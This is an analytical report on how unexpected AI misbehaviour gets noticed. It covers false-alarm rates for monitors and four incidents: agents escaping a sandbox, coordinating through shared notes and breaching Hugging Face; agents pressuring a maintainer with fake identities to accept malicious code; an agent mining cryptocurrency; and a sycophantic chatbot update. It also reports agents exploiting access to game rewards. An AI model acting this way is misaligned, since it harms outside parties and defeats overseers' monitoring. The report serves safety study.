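When misbehaviour is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections, as they do with rare network attacks. Suppose a company checks 1,000,000 transcripts, and 10 contain a kind of misbehaviour nobody has described. If the detector catches 50% of such cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, it will flag about 5 of the 10 cases and about 10,000 harmless transcripts.

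- Real alerts: 10 × 0.50 = 5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

About one alert in 2,000 is real. If a person spends five minutes on each alert, reading them all takes around 830 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless transcript in 200,000. This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because a large share of their transcripts contain misbehaviour (just over half in TRACE).

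A second detector could check the alerts. If it also caught 50% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would leave about 100 false alarms and 2 or 3 real cases, which a person could read in a day or so. But models tend to make the same mistakes. In a sample from TRACE, the three best judges all flagged the same 3.5% of harmless transcripts. With independent errors, each would have had to flag about a third of the harmless transcripts to produce that much overlap.

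The reviewers also have to recognise a real failure when they see one. Five strange transcripts scattered among 10,000 false alarms may each look like a minor oddity, especially if different people read them. Grouping similar alerts would help if the five had something visible in common. The anomaly detectors in the earlier report from Johnston's project did better on whole batches than on individual cases.

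The calculation also assumes the 50% catch rate, and nobody can measure that rate for a kind of misbehaviour before finding examples of it. When UK AISI built a monitor for models that cheat on its tests, its researchers repeatedly adjusted it to reduce false alarms, and they used cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much it missed. They treat the monitor's counts as a lower bound. Each adjustment could have removed alerts about unfamiliar cheating along with the false alarms, and those cases would not reveal the loss if they included only cheating that people already knew how to recognise.

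## Real incidents of unexpected AI behaviour, and what noticed them

Real incidents differ from benchmarks as evidence because nobody planted them and investigators can often trace what raised the alarm. In each of the four incidents below, which date from April 2025 to July 2026, the first warning came from people or ordinary security tools rather than from a monitor built to watch the AI system.

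### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that examined the attack independently, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were involved.

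The first warning came more than six weeks before the break-in. Agents could install software from an internal server called Artifactory, and in May some agents in training began leaving notes there for one another. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone could upload a missing file. By 26 May agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The report doesn't mention any action that followed.

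On 27 June a security tool flagged something scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents then used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. A second alert followed, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator rights on the server. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaw. But the incident response leaders still didn't know how much the message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and early the next day agents were back on the internet. One of the two models had been in training while the first message board was open, and its agents soon built another out of folder names.

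OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that an unknown attacker had got in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to begin shutting the tests down five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

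OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly calls them warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. By 27 June staff had a genuine alert and a correct explanation of it, but judged it too minor to stop a test. Much the same had happened with the C shell crash.

This account of who knew what comes mainly from OpenAI, because Redwood Research did not examine the company's own investigation. The Decoder, citing Reuters, adds that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

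Most of the behaviour was familiar. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which OpenAI classes as reward hacking, a problem it has studied for a decade. Breaking in with leaked passwords is also an old harm. The notes are the best candidate for new behaviour. Researchers had written about AI systems colluding, but they often had in mind copies of one model plotting against their overseers. These agents had separate tasks and swapped files, passwords and tips, as strangers might on an internet forum.

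The security tools flagged the scan and the odd account activity, both of which they would also have flagged in a human intruder. People noticed the notes, in May and again in June, but did not treat them as a danger in themselves. OpenAI's new rules for escalating incidents will cover unauthorised coordination between agents, a category added about three months after staff first saw this behaviour.

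### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face caught the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI did. The agents first got data out of Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it detected them the following week. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort the many signals from its security tools, and says it found the attack by correlating those signals.

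Hugging Face later published a timeline of the attack. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of security produced signals during the attack, but the alerts did not get high enough priority, and nobody had a full view of the attack while it was running. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

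A learned monitor on the victim's side therefore helped to catch this attack. It was used to detect intruders, which are an old kind of harm, and it could do this without identifying them as AI agents or recognising that they were trying to pass a test. Hugging Face worked out from the pattern of activity that an AI system was responsible, but not whose it was.

Language models also helped Hugging Face reconstruct over 17,000 recorded actions afterwards. Some of the evidence was unreadable at first because the agents had compressed and scrambled what they took. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the stolen secrets.

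The first models Hugging Face tried refused much of this work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. A learned auditor can evidently fail by refusing to investigate, even when it has the knowledge to find the answer.

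### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI had its own incident later that month, while comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test hacking skills. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, agents took action against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose.

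AISI's *Incident Report* dates the behaviour to 25–28 July. On the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code, and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

This response was far quicker than OpenAI's, but the alert came up to three days after the behaviour began, and only because the agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub. The alert would not have gone off if the agent had deceived people over an ordinary connection, and AISI had no monitor checking for deception during the test.

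People outside AISI had already recognised the code as suspicious. A maintainer refused it, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. At least one objection must have come before AISI ended the runs, because the agent responded to a public challenge by editing its earlier posts to look harmless. These people had no way of knowing that the code came from a government safety test.

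AISI calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", and writes that deception of this kind by an AI system had been largely theoretical until recently. But the technique had been used several years earlier, when accounts that were probably fake pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool, to share control with a contributor who later added a back door. A developer discovered the back door in 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. The AISI incident looks like a recombination, because an AI agent used a human attacker's method without anyone asking it to.

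One agent in the AISI test also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. OpenAI's agents had done much the same on Artifactory. Since this happened at two organisations within weeks, it is probably a general failure mode rather than an oddity of one server.

Both organisations also found that tasks with no permitted solution encouraged the behaviour. In some AISI runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although in others the agent misbehaved even with correct instructions. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

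(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

This gives a monitor a hint about where to look, and nobody has to guess what a frustrated agent will do next.

AISI is adding a monitor that can block actions while a test is running, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic paused some outside security tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic has also measured the behaviour in simulations, where Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. In October, AISI reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in its own replays but remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

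### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

ROME is an agent that a team at Alibaba trained by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. In a December 2025 paper, the team reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected an outside intruder or a misconfigured network. But the alerts kept recurring at irregular times, so the researchers compared them with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. Nobody had asked it to mine anything. It had also opened a connection to an outside machine that could have let someone through the firewall.

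Like AddressSanitizer, the firewall checked for an outcome, whatever its cause. People had set it up with human intruders in mind, and hijacking other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency was already a common crime. The firewall could not identify the team's own model as the source, so the researchers had to establish that by matching the times.

Writers on AI safety had also anticipated this kind of behaviour, arguing since at least 2008 that a capable agent would tend to acquire resources, whatever its goal. ROME is weak evidence for that argument, because the agent may have stumbled on mining while trying things out.

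It isn't clear how long the mining went on before the first alert. The firewall would not have detected an agent that wasted the same computing power on calculations that stayed on the server. The team responded mainly by adding training examples of safe conduct, which changes the agent but not how it is monitored.

### GPT-4o's flattery

The last failure involved an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas and endorsing harmful decisions, which no security alert could have caught. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

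The update had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and said in May that none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a harm nobody was measuring. Researchers had described sycophancy in chatbots by 2023, and some at OpenAI were studying related problems, so a list of known failures would have included it. But the tests used to decide whether to release the update didn't check for it.

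The user trials were misleading. People tend to enjoy flattery, so approval scores rise as the flattery gets worse. OpenAI later said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem, so the training and one of the checks on it were both biased towards flattery.

The testers did better because they were not limited to a list of faults. But they could offer only an impression, while OpenAI's measurements were all favourable. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would let concerns like these block a release even when the scores look good. The second change is more useful for catching faults that nobody has named yet.

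| Incident | Described beforehand? | First signal | Time before the developer or tester stopped it | Check added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Cheating and break-ins, yes; notes between separate agents, only loosely | Staff, in late May | Nearly eight weeks | AI monitor extended to training and tests |
| AISI's test | Yes as a human technique; for AI, mostly in theory | Outsiders who distrusted the code; for AISI, an alert about Tor | Up to three days, including an hour after the alert | Monitoring of tests as they run |
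| ROME | Yes, as a crime by human intruders | Firewall | Unknown | None reported; safer training examples |
| GPT-4o | Yes, by 2023 | Expert testers, before release | Three days after release | Tests for sycophancy |

### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

By July 2026, OpenAI had for some time used a learned monitor to read the written reasoning of the coding agents its staff use. But it had mostly not applied this monitoring to research work such as the ExploitGym tests.

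Since the incident, OpenAI has been extending the monitor to the training and testing of its most capable models. The monitor checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, reward hacking, data theft, evasion of safeguards, sabotage and destructive behaviour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

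OpenAI says the current version would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true, but the test used a case OpenAI already knew about. The company says it has improved its ability to find the kinds of behaviour involved "with the benefit of hindsight". Similarly, Coverity's new rule found Heartbleed after engineers had studied the bug.

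A second experiment is somewhat better evidence. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Nobody had designed the reviewer around the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, so we can't tell whether the reviewer would also have flagged most harmless actions.

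The August report does not give the number of alerts the monitor has raised, or describe any that fell outside the monitor's categories. Those categories are broad, and most of what the agents did in July fits at least one. The first note on the message board is harder to classify, because an agent that asks whether anyone has a missing file isn't obviously deceiving, stealing or sabotaging. A language model might still flag the note as a strange thing for an isolated agent to write. OpenAI plans to search for new failure modes with alignment audits rather than with the monitor.

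One of the new procedures doesn't depend on categories. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test. They can follow the rule without understanding the behaviour. If most pages are false alarms, as tends to happen when real misbehaviour is rare, staff will pause many harmless experiments and may start to dismiss pages too quickly.

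### Incidents nobody noticed

Like Stone's count of zero-days, this comparison includes only what somebody noticed. Three of the four incidents involved suspicious network traffic, and the fourth involved a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A model that quietly did slightly worse research than it could would have produced no suspicious traffic and had no such number of users to notice the problem, so the prominence of firewalls and security tools here is weak evidence of which failures are common.

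Searches of old records reveal only some of what people missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company reported on 30 July, in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.

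Anthropic then searched a larger set of transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts with simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe.

The search found all four incidents, but four is a very small sample. A search that catches half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance (0.5⁴) of catching all four. The people who designed the search also already knew what the four looked like. AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its own old transcripts for behaviour like that seen in July, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

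OpenAI found more incidents when it searched its training records. In one, it had told an agent to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had unrestricted rights on the machine, used them to take control, and changed the time directly. In another, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but found a way to copy it. Both agents received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

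The records of these cases already existed, and models that could read them were available, but OpenAI found the cases only after its researchers had a description to search for, which they got from the Hugging Face attack.
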